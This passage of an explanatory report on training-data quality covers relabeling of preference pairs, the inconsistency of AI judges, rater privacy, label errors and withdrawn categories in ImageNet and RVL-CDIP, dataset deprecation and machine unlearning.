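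| Disputed pairs reversed and put back, with human guidance | 73.0 | 83.0 |

After eight rounds, reversing labels added four points with human guidance and almost nothing without it. Reversing a label improves the data only if the original was wrong. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 92% of the reversals from Skywork's full method, but with only 57% of those suggested by one of the company's older reward models, which is close to what reversing labels at random could achieve.

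Even with the full method, human checkers disagreed with 14% of the sampled labels it had kept. If the sample represents all 26 million pairs, that is about 3.6 million disputed labels, though some of the disagreements must come from checkers judging inconsistently.

A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 290,000 of the cleaned pairs (1.8% of the early collection), outscored the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

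In another test, most of the benefit of human labeling came from giving raters better instructions and a way to check facts. The same raters labeled three sets of response pairs, each in a different way. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised a reward model's score by 0.4 points. Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points, so this gain could be chance. When the raters also saw the AI's notes, the gain was 1.1 points. When they followed the full protocol, which included search engines and AI assistants, it was 3.2 points.

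This seems to conflict with Meta's finding that single, noisy labels trained a reward model as well as unanimous ones. But Meta's raters all followed similar guidelines, so many of their mistakes probably canceled out. Skywork's pairs came from dozens of projects with different judges and ideas of a good answer. In early trials, Liu and colleagues noticed that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting, though they consider this effect under-studied.

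The benchmarks may also overstate the performance of a method that favors clear-cut pairs, because many test pairs are clear-cut too. But on real votes from Chatbot Arena, the main 8-billion-parameter model matched people's choices 77.3% of the time, up from 64.2% for the previous best open model.

### Can AI judges replace inconsistent raters?

The best case for AI relabeling comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues labeled their gold pairs again in four ways and counted how often the new labels matched the old:

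| Who relabeled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human guidance and similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

AI with human examples reproduced the gold labels better than unaided people. But raters had created those labels with AI notes and AI assistants, which gives the AI methods an advantage. On the subjective pairs, a high score may also mean that the AI had learned the habits of fewer than 20 raters. The result is more convincing for mathematics, code and factual questions, where answers can be checked. The team found AI with tools faster and usually cheaper than people for these tasks, and sometimes the only practical option, since most raters aren't experts in every subject.

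AI judges also contradict themselves. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, gave three open models the same judging tasks three times with the same prompts and settings. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two conversations or calls a tie, the most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. When three verdicts aren't unanimous, at most one of the three possible pairs matches. Two runs therefore agreed at most

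$$0.613 + \frac{0.387}{3} \approx 74\%$$

of the time. That isn't much better than the 68% for the ten people who judged chatbot answers again after three days, although the tasks were different. The judges did better on a simpler task, deciding whether a summary was consistent with an article. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 there, compared with 0.27 to 0.56 on MT-Bench. These models are far behind the best of 2026, which may waver less.

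A developer can make a judge give the same answer to a question every time by turning off the randomness in how it picks words, but this didn't make the judges more accurate. On the summaries, the best judge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries) of 79.4% in an ordinary run, 79.2% without randomness and 80.6% when Haldar and Hockenmaier took the majority of three runs. Without randomness, the judge is still wrong about one time in five, and asking it again can't reveal those errors because its answers never change.

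Taking the majority label from several runs removes some of the judge's inconsistency, but it can't remove a preference that appears in every run. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) looks for such a preference in GPT-4's labels by scoring 500 UltraFeedback pairs with other models. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the stored winner 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while a scorer trained to judge safety agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly but significantly below chance. This suggests that the labels favor helpfulness when it conflicts with safety. A developer who wants to put safety first could therefore train a model on the wrong preference, even if the labels look consistent.

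When an AI judge disagrees with a stored label, it's also unclear which one is wrong. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to check five public datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, it agreed with 70–80% of the stored pairs. But in Skywork's tests the same reward model matched 63.1% of human votes from Chatbot Arena, so many of the disagreements could be errors by the reward model. Its scores can still help filter data. Djuhera and colleagues combined them with ratings of prompt quality to select pairs from all five datasets. The resulting dataset was 30% smaller than the best of the five, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks.

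AI relabeling therefore works best where people have already labeled similar cases carefully and can check a sample of the changes. Otherwise, it replaces the scattered errors of many raters with the systematic errors of one AI judge, which don't cancel out however many pairs it labels.

### What to record with each judgment

Most of the repairs in this and earlier cases depended on information that a chosen/rejected file leaves out. A judgment that someone may want to reuse needs at least these fields:

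| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The prompt and both responses in full | Asking again, or checking the responses against a new rule |
| The models that wrote the responses, with versions | Seeing how far the data is from the current policy's outputs |
| The date of the judgment | Finding labels that predate a change in facts, rules or tastes |
| The guideline version, with its text | Sorting labels after a rule change, and knowing whether "chosen" meant more helpful or less harmful |
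| A pseudonym for the rater | Telling a wavering rater from a divided group, and removing one careless person's work |
| The strength of the preference and the reason for it | Giving less weight to near ties, and catching a 10 next to a negative critique |
| A link between repeats of the same item | Measuring self-agreement |
| Permitted uses | Knowing whether the license and the rater's consent cover a new purpose |

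If the rater is an AI, its "pseudonym" should be the exact model version, prompt, sampling settings and any human examples in the prompt, because changing any of these can change the labels.

The dataset also needs a version number and a log of changes. Each log entry should give the old label, the new label and the reason, so that a developer can undo a bad correction. With UltraFeedback, such a log could have separated the winners that changed because of the fault from the much larger number that changed because Argilla used different scores. Developers should also record which version each model trained on, so that they can tell which models a newly discovered fault affects.

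Liu and colleagues track permissions in three files: one for the license terms, one for the origin of each source dataset, and one for what later users have to do. A license doesn't guarantee that raters consented to every use it allows. Someone who agreed to help test one chatbot may not have agreed to help train a commercial product.

### Publishing individual raters' labels

A developer can calculate a majority from individual labels but can't recover the labels from the majority. Anyone who later objects to a majority vote, or wants to know what the minority thought, needs the original labels. NVIDIA releases up to three scores for each pair but no rater identifiers, so outsiders can see that people disagreed but not whether the same person always dissents. PRISM links scores to raters, which let Ghafouri and colleagues find people who contradicted themselves.

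Linking a rater's choices under one pseudonym also creates a privacy risk, even though it hides the rater's name. A set of 300 choices about politics, religion and sex may reveal a great deal about someone, while a single choice between two answers about immigration reveals little. If the file also gives the rater's country, language, exact times and written reasons, a colleague might recognize the person. NVIDIA's 6,400 raters came from 77 countries, an average of 83 per country, and some countries probably had only a few.

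Scanning text for personal details doesn't remove this risk. Liu and colleagues had a language model scan their dataset, and it flagged 28,197 samples that might contain personal information and rated 1,478 of them highly sensitive. Such a scan can find a phone number in a prompt, but it can't detect when a rater's pattern of choices reveals her religion.

A developer can reduce the risk by publishing the month of each judgment instead of the exact time, giving raters a new pseudonym for each project, and sharing written reasons only with approved researchers. New pseudonyms prevent outsiders from following a rater across projects, but they also make changes of mind harder to study. The developer can keep a private key that links the pseudonyms. It needs one anyway if raters can withdraw their consent, because it has to know which judgments to delete.

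### An audit by asking again

Suppose a company with a complete record wants to know whether its two-year-old comparisons still hold. It picks 200 at random, mixes them with other work, and has the original raters judge them again without seeing their earlier answers. The new answers match the stored ones in 148 cases, or 74%.

That figure means little without knowing how often these raters normally repeat themselves. The company therefore also repeats 200 recent comparisons after a few weeks, and 170 of them match, or 85%. The gap is 11 percentage points, with a standard error of

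$$\sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{200} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{200}} \approx 0.040$$

so it is about 0.11/0.040 = 2.75 standard errors. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 0.6% of the time. Something more than ordinary inconsistency is probably at work. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 19 points, so the company has good evidence of a problem but only a rough idea of its size.

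Several details could spoil the comparison:

- If new raters judged the old pairs, the company should compare the 74% with its usual between-rater agreement. Two of Dsouza and Kovatchev's students chose the same response only 59% of the time, and by that standard 74% would be very good.
- If raters remembered some of the recent pairs, the 85% is too high.
- If the old pairs are closer calls than the recent ones, people would contradict themselves more often on them even if nothing had changed.
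- If a few raters supplied most of the answers, the 200 judgments aren't independent and the real standard error is larger than 0.040.

If none of these applies, the company can estimate how many preferences have reversed. Say a share *c* of the old pairs now has the opposite usual answer, and raters waver as much as before. Unchanged pairs should match 85% of the time and reversed ones 15%, so

$$0.85(1-c) + 0.15c = 0.74$$

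which gives *c* ≈ 0.16. About 31 of the 200 pairs would have reversed. The other mismatches are ordinary wavering, so the company shouldn't simply replace all 52 old labels with the new answers.

Asking about those 52 pairs a third time could confirm that the change is lasting before the company pays to relabel thousands, though it wouldn't settle every pair. If raters are only wavering, the third answer should match the second in about half the pairs, or 26. If 16% of preferences have reversed, the two should match in about 37.

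The dates and guideline versions may then show where the problem is. Suppose 60 of the 200 pairs predate a new rule on refusals, and only 33 of them match (55%), while 115 of the other 140 do (82%, close to the normal 85%). The company can keep the comparisons made under the new rule and pay people to judge the earlier ones again, starting with those that involve refusals.

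## ImageNet: relabelling and withdrawing labels already in use

A company that relabels its own archive can't recall the copies other people have already used. The best-documented example is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers at Princeton and Stanford created in 2009 and that grew to 14 million images. Most research uses a subset of 1,000 categories, with about 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 usually used for testing. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet cut the error rate on this subset from about 25% to 16% (counting an answer as right if the correct label was among five guesses), which helped start the boom in deep learning. Because ImageNet's labels name objects, most are either right or wrong, so their errors are easier to count than errors in preferences.

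### One yes-or-no question per photograph

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how researchers labelled the images. They took category names from WordNet, a database of English words, and searched the web for each name in several languages. They then showed the results to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and asked whether each image contained the object. At least ten workers judged a sample from each category, and the researchers used these judgments to set the number of votes required, which was higher for "Burmese cat" than for "cat". When the researchers checked 1,500 test images themselves, they found five errors, an accuracy of 99.7%.

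That check repeated the question put to workers, which was about one proposed label. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, give the example of a feather boa labeled "quill". A worker asked only about quills might say yes, but would probably have picked "feather boa" from a list with both. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse also got only one label, usually the word someone had searched for. The worker's "yes" could be correct about the proposed label, but the benchmark used it as the answer to what the picture shows.

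Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had a trained team label all 50,000 test images again with the help of AI suggestions. Their counts show how the original labels have held up:

| Original label | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and no other category applies | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Correct, but other categories apply too | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Wrong; one other category applies | 2,763 | 5.5% |
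| Wrong; several other categories apply | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| Wrong; no ImageNet category applies | 1,886 | 3.8% |

About 12% of the labels are wrong, and almost a third are correct but incomplete. The new labels also depend on rules, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. Volkov and colleagues had expected to settle these rules in advance, but they kept revising them while labeling and then went back over images they had already labeled. The participants in Shankar's study revised their criteria in much the same way.

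### Finding errors with confident learning

Checking every label is expensive, so Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a model to choose which ones people should check. Their method, confident learning, works as follows:

1. A model estimates the probability of every category for each image, without having trained on that image.
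2. For each category *j*, the method averages the model's probability of *j* over all images labeled *j*. This average is the threshold *t*_j.
3. An image labeled *i* counts as probably belonging to *j* if the model's probability of *j* is at least *t*_j. If several categories qualify, the most probable one counts.
4. The method rescales these counts to match the number of images with each label. The share of images whose probable category differs from their label is the estimated error rate.
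5. If the estimate is 10%, the method flags the 10% of images whose given label trails the best alternative by the most.
6. Five people look at each flagged image and choose the given label, the model's alternative, both or neither. It counts as an error if fewer than three choose the given label.

The threshold for a set of examples *X*_j labeled *j* is

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j \mid x)$$

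If the model gives images labeled "tiger" an average tiger probability of 0.8, that average is the threshold for tigers. An image labeled "cheetah" counts as a probable tiger if its tiger probability is 0.85, but not if it is 0.6. The threshold is lower for categories where the model's average probability is lower.

Confident learning flagged 5,440 ImageNet test images as possibly mislabelled, and workers confirmed errors in 2,916 of them, or 5.8% of the test set. Across ten popular datasets, the error rate averaged at least 3.3%, with individual rates ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for a collection of doodles.

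These rates are minimums, because nobody had checked the images the method had passed. Experts then reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, spending about 67 seconds on each instead of the workers' five. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since about nine-tenths of the images were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate for ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%. Both labels were correct for many of the images counted as errors. Leaving those out lowers the estimate to about 9%, closer to the 12% that Volkov and colleagues found.

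### When a higher score stops meaning better vision

Beyer and colleagues wanted to know whether newer models were better at recognizing objects or just better at predicting ImageNet's labels. They used models to propose an average of about seven labels for each test image. For 24,889 images, five people then judged whether each proposed label applied. A statistical model estimated how error-prone each person was and combined their answers. A prediction counted as correct if it matched any of the labels that were kept.

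Among the lower-scoring half of the models, which were mostly older, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones. Among the higher-scoring half, it came with only 0.51. Some flattening is normal as scores approach 100%, but there is also direct evidence that models had learned the labelers' habits. Photographs labeled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Picking one of the correct labels at random would match the original label 30% of the time, but a leading model called Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time. VGG16, a much older model, already matched it 60% of the time.

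Northcutt and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared 34 models on the 1,428 images for which workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet-Large ranked first on the original, wrong labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. The overall ranking on the full test set hardly changed, so this doesn't make ResNet-18 the better model. The corrections were also limited to categories that ResNet-50, a related model, had suggested, which may have favored ResNet-18.

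By 2026, correcting ImageNet's labels raised accuracy scores least for the models that had learned most from the original labels. With the corrected labels from Volkov and colleagues, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%. The new scoring accepts any correct label, so every model should have gained something. A reward model that matches stored judgments unusually well may likewise have learned its raters' habits along with their preferences.

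### Errors that look correct to the detector

Confident learning works best when mistakes are rare and scattered, but RVL-CDIP has many mistakes of the same kind. This dataset contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, labelled with 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven undergraduate volunteers checked every page over about two years, and the project leader reviewed each label they rejected or doubted.

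They found that 11.8% of the labels on the 40,000 test pages were wrong or uncertain. Confident learning, run with eleven different models, estimated this share at between 2.0% and 6.0%. The pages it flagged contained only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels, with the lowest percentage coming from the most accurate model.

A better model can be worse at finding wrong labels because it learns the labelers' mistakes more exactly. Suppose the dataset contains many short memos, and the original labelers called 70% of them letters. A model trained on these labels gives a short memo a 70% chance of being a letter and a 30% chance of being a memo. If the threshold, its average confidence on pages labeled "memo", is 0.9, the mislabeled memos fall far below it and the method misses them. It would catch them only if no more than about one short memo in ten had the wrong label. In the real dataset, 84%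 of the pages that reviewers moved from "letter" to another category were memos.

The method can even flag the wrong pages. Many pages in RVL-CDIP are placeholders that read "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", and most of these are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 placeholders in the test set. The 43 placeholders with that label therefore looked correctly labelled. The other 11 looked like errors, and relabelling them to match the predictions would have made them "advertisement" too.

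The best published model matches 98.8% of the test labels, although about 10.8% of those labels are faulty. Even if all of its misses fell on faulty labels, it would still reproduce about 89% of the faulty labels. Memorization may be part of the reason, since 35.2% of test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data.

Some of these "errors" are disagreements about definitions. RVL-CDIP came without category definitions, so Larson and Leach wrote their own after studying the pages. They assigned scanned checks to "budget" because checks were more common there than under "invoice". An original labeler who put a check under "invoice" broke no rule that existed at the time. The 11.8% is therefore the share of labels that fail or can't be settled under the new criteria, and it doesn't measure how many were assigned carelessly.

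Preference data has the same weakness. The Fudan team used ten reward models to find and flip doubtful labels in Anthropic's dataset, but all ten had been trained on those labels. If most raters preferred confident replies with broken web links, all ten models could learn to score such replies higher, and the labels would look reliable. Training more models on the same labels wouldn't help, so people need to use written criteria to check a random sample of the labels that the models didn't flag. If they find 40 errors in 400, the error rate among the unflagged labels is about 10%, give or take three percentage points.

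### Removing the "person" categories

Some labels should be withdrawn even if they are accurate. The full ImageNet inherited 2,832 categories of people from WordNet, including slurs. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) judged 1,593 of them unsafe. According to The Art Newspaper (2019), 438 of these were offensive in any context, and the other 1,155 could be offensive depending on how they were used. The team, which included some of ImageNet's creators, had disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019 while it worked on the problem.

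The judges were 12 graduate students from four countries, and *Towards Fairer Datasets* acknowledges that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time. This is concept drift, since a word judged inoffensive in 2009 may be judged offensive ten years later, even if the photograph is the same. A word counted as "safe" if it wasn't offensive, even if no one could tell from a photograph whether the label was true.

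Yang and colleagues therefore also asked workers how easily they could picture each remaining category, so that they could remove those a photograph can't show, such as "philanthropist". The cleaned version, released in 2021, removed 2,702 categories (ImageNet, 2021). It did not change the popular 1,000-category subset, so most published test results were unaffected.

Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, found 25,593 images from deleted categories still in the new version under other labels. Some changes were harmless, such as from "songstress" to "singer", but none of the people in the photographs had consented to either label.

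### Copies that outlast a withdrawal

Luccioni and Crawford also checked which version of the full ImageNet developers had used to train 65 models in a popular public library:

| Version | Models |
|---|---|
| Cleaned version of 2021 | 1 |
| Official version of 2011, no longer on ImageNet's site | 24 |
| Google's own copy | 32 |
| Microsoft's own copy | 6 |
| A smaller version processed by other researchers | 2 |

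Many of these models predate the cleaned version, but only one of the 20 trained since its release used it. Some developers may have kept the old version to compare their results with earlier ones. Others may not have known about the change, or may have had a copy on their own servers that ImageNet could not change.

Withdrawn data also survives in derived datasets. MIT took down 80 Million Tiny Images over racist and offensive content (VentureBeat, *MIT takes down 80 million tiny images data set*), but CIFAR-10, a small test set drawn from it, is still widely used. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that withdrawn datasets often continue to appear even in peer-reviewed papers. It recommends that repositories keep a permanent page for each withdrawn dataset, with its original description and the reasons for withdrawal, so that anyone following an old reference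 learns that it was withdrawn.

In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues proposed a standard procedure for deprecating a dataset, which means telling people to stop using it. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) lists its parts. The examples in the second column are invented, and apply the procedure to a preference dataset:

| Part of the procedure | Example |
|---|---|
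| Reasons | Many "chosen" replies in one part of the data are harmful |
| How removal will work and how to limit the damage | The owner takes down the file and offers a corrected version with the same item numbers |
| Appeals | A team halfway through a long study asks to keep using it |
| Timeline | Downloads stop in three months |
| Access afterwards | Researchers can apply for a copy to study models trained on it |
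| Publication check | Authors confirm that they didn't use the withdrawn version |

The people who made a dataset may have moved on and not be around to start this process, so *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes letting government agencies, industry groups or public-interest groups publish lists of deprecated benchmarks. It also allows for a partial update when only some of the data is bad. Neither proposal has much force outside academic publishing, because publication checks don't apply to companies that don't publish papers.

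A public record of what changed can cause harm. Larson and Leach found sensitive personal data on 15,956 pages of RVL-CDIP, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. They replaced most of the details with realistic invented ones and released the result. They didn't publish a list of the changes, because the original pages are still online and identity thieves could have used the list to find the sensitive data. A public log of which conversations a company had removed from its feedback data for privacy reasons could create the same risk.

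### What deletion does to a trained model

Deleting a judgment from a file doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Suppose 100 raters compared two drafts and 80 chose A, then ten of those 80 withdrew their consent. The share choosing A falls from 80% to 78% (70 of 90), and the difference in Bradley-Terry scores falls from 1.39 to 1.25. The existing reward model keeps the old difference until the developer retrains it.

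Retraining the reward model doesn't update the policy, which may have exaggerated the difference. Under the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A instead of B by

$$e^{(s_A - s_B)/\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, the factor is 16 with the ten judgments and about 12 without them. To remove their influence, the developer has to retrain the reward model, go back to a copy of the policy from before it trained against the old one, and repeat the reinforcement learning. With DPO, the developer has to go back to the starting model and train on the remaining pairs.

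Even that can leave some of the influence in place, because raters may since have compared answers that the old policy wrote, or another model may have trained on those answers. To remove all of the influence, a developer would have to follow it through every later version.

Deleting a judgment because it is wrong or out of date is rarely worth the effort, since new training can override old labels. In OpenAI's experiment, a rule-based reward restored the current style of refusal while outdated labels stayed in the data. But better model behavior doesn't address the complaint of a rater who withdraws consent. Her choices probably had little effect among hundreds of thousands, but a language model can memorize text, so anything personal she typed into a conversation matters more than which reply she preferred.

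### How far machine unlearning helps

Machine unlearning is meant to produce the model that the developer would have had without the deleted data, with less computation than full retraining. In one exact method, the developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and averages their predictions. When someone asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the models that were trained on that person's data.

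Sharding could work for reward models if the developer plans for it. Suppose there are ten shards and a rater withdraws all 50 of their judgments. If the developer distributed the judgments at random, the chance that any given shard contains none of them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so all ten models would probably need retraining. If the developer put all of each rater's judgments in one shard, only one model needs retraining. But each model then learns from a tenth of the data and a tenth of the raters. Sharding also doesn't help with the policy, which learned from the average of all ten models.

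Approximate methods change the trained model directly, for example by training it to do worse on the deleted examples. With preferences, this can easily go too far. A model that never saw a particular comparison would probably still prefer the same reply, because people made similar choices in thousands of other pairs. Training the model against the deleted choice could teach it the opposite preference, when the aim was only to remove that comparison's influence.

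Unlearning is also hard to verify. By 2025, researchers had repeatedly recovered supposedly forgotten facts from language models with a little further training, or by storing the model's weights at lower precision. The information was still in the model but harder to reach. The most convincing test is to compare the result with a model retrained without the data, but a developer who can do that retraining doesn't need unlearning. For now, approximate unlearning is better suited to suppressing an unwanted behavior than to guaranteeing that someone's data is gone.

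### What users' feedback terms allow

Companies' terms reflect these limits. Under the consumer terms it announced in August 2025, Anthropic keeps conversations for up to five years if the user allows training on them, and for 30 days otherwise. The five-year period also applies to users' feedback on Claude's answers. Deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training but doesn't remove it from models Anthropic has already trained.

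Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, if a user clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company could train on the entire conversation, even if the user had opted out of training. The user might have thought she was only commenting on one answer.

A judgment stored for five years can become outdated, because in that time the developer may replace its models and guidelines several times and the person who gave the judgment may change their mind. A short storage limit would protect users better, but it would also delete the old answers that a developer needs for comparison when it audits judgments by asking the same questions again.
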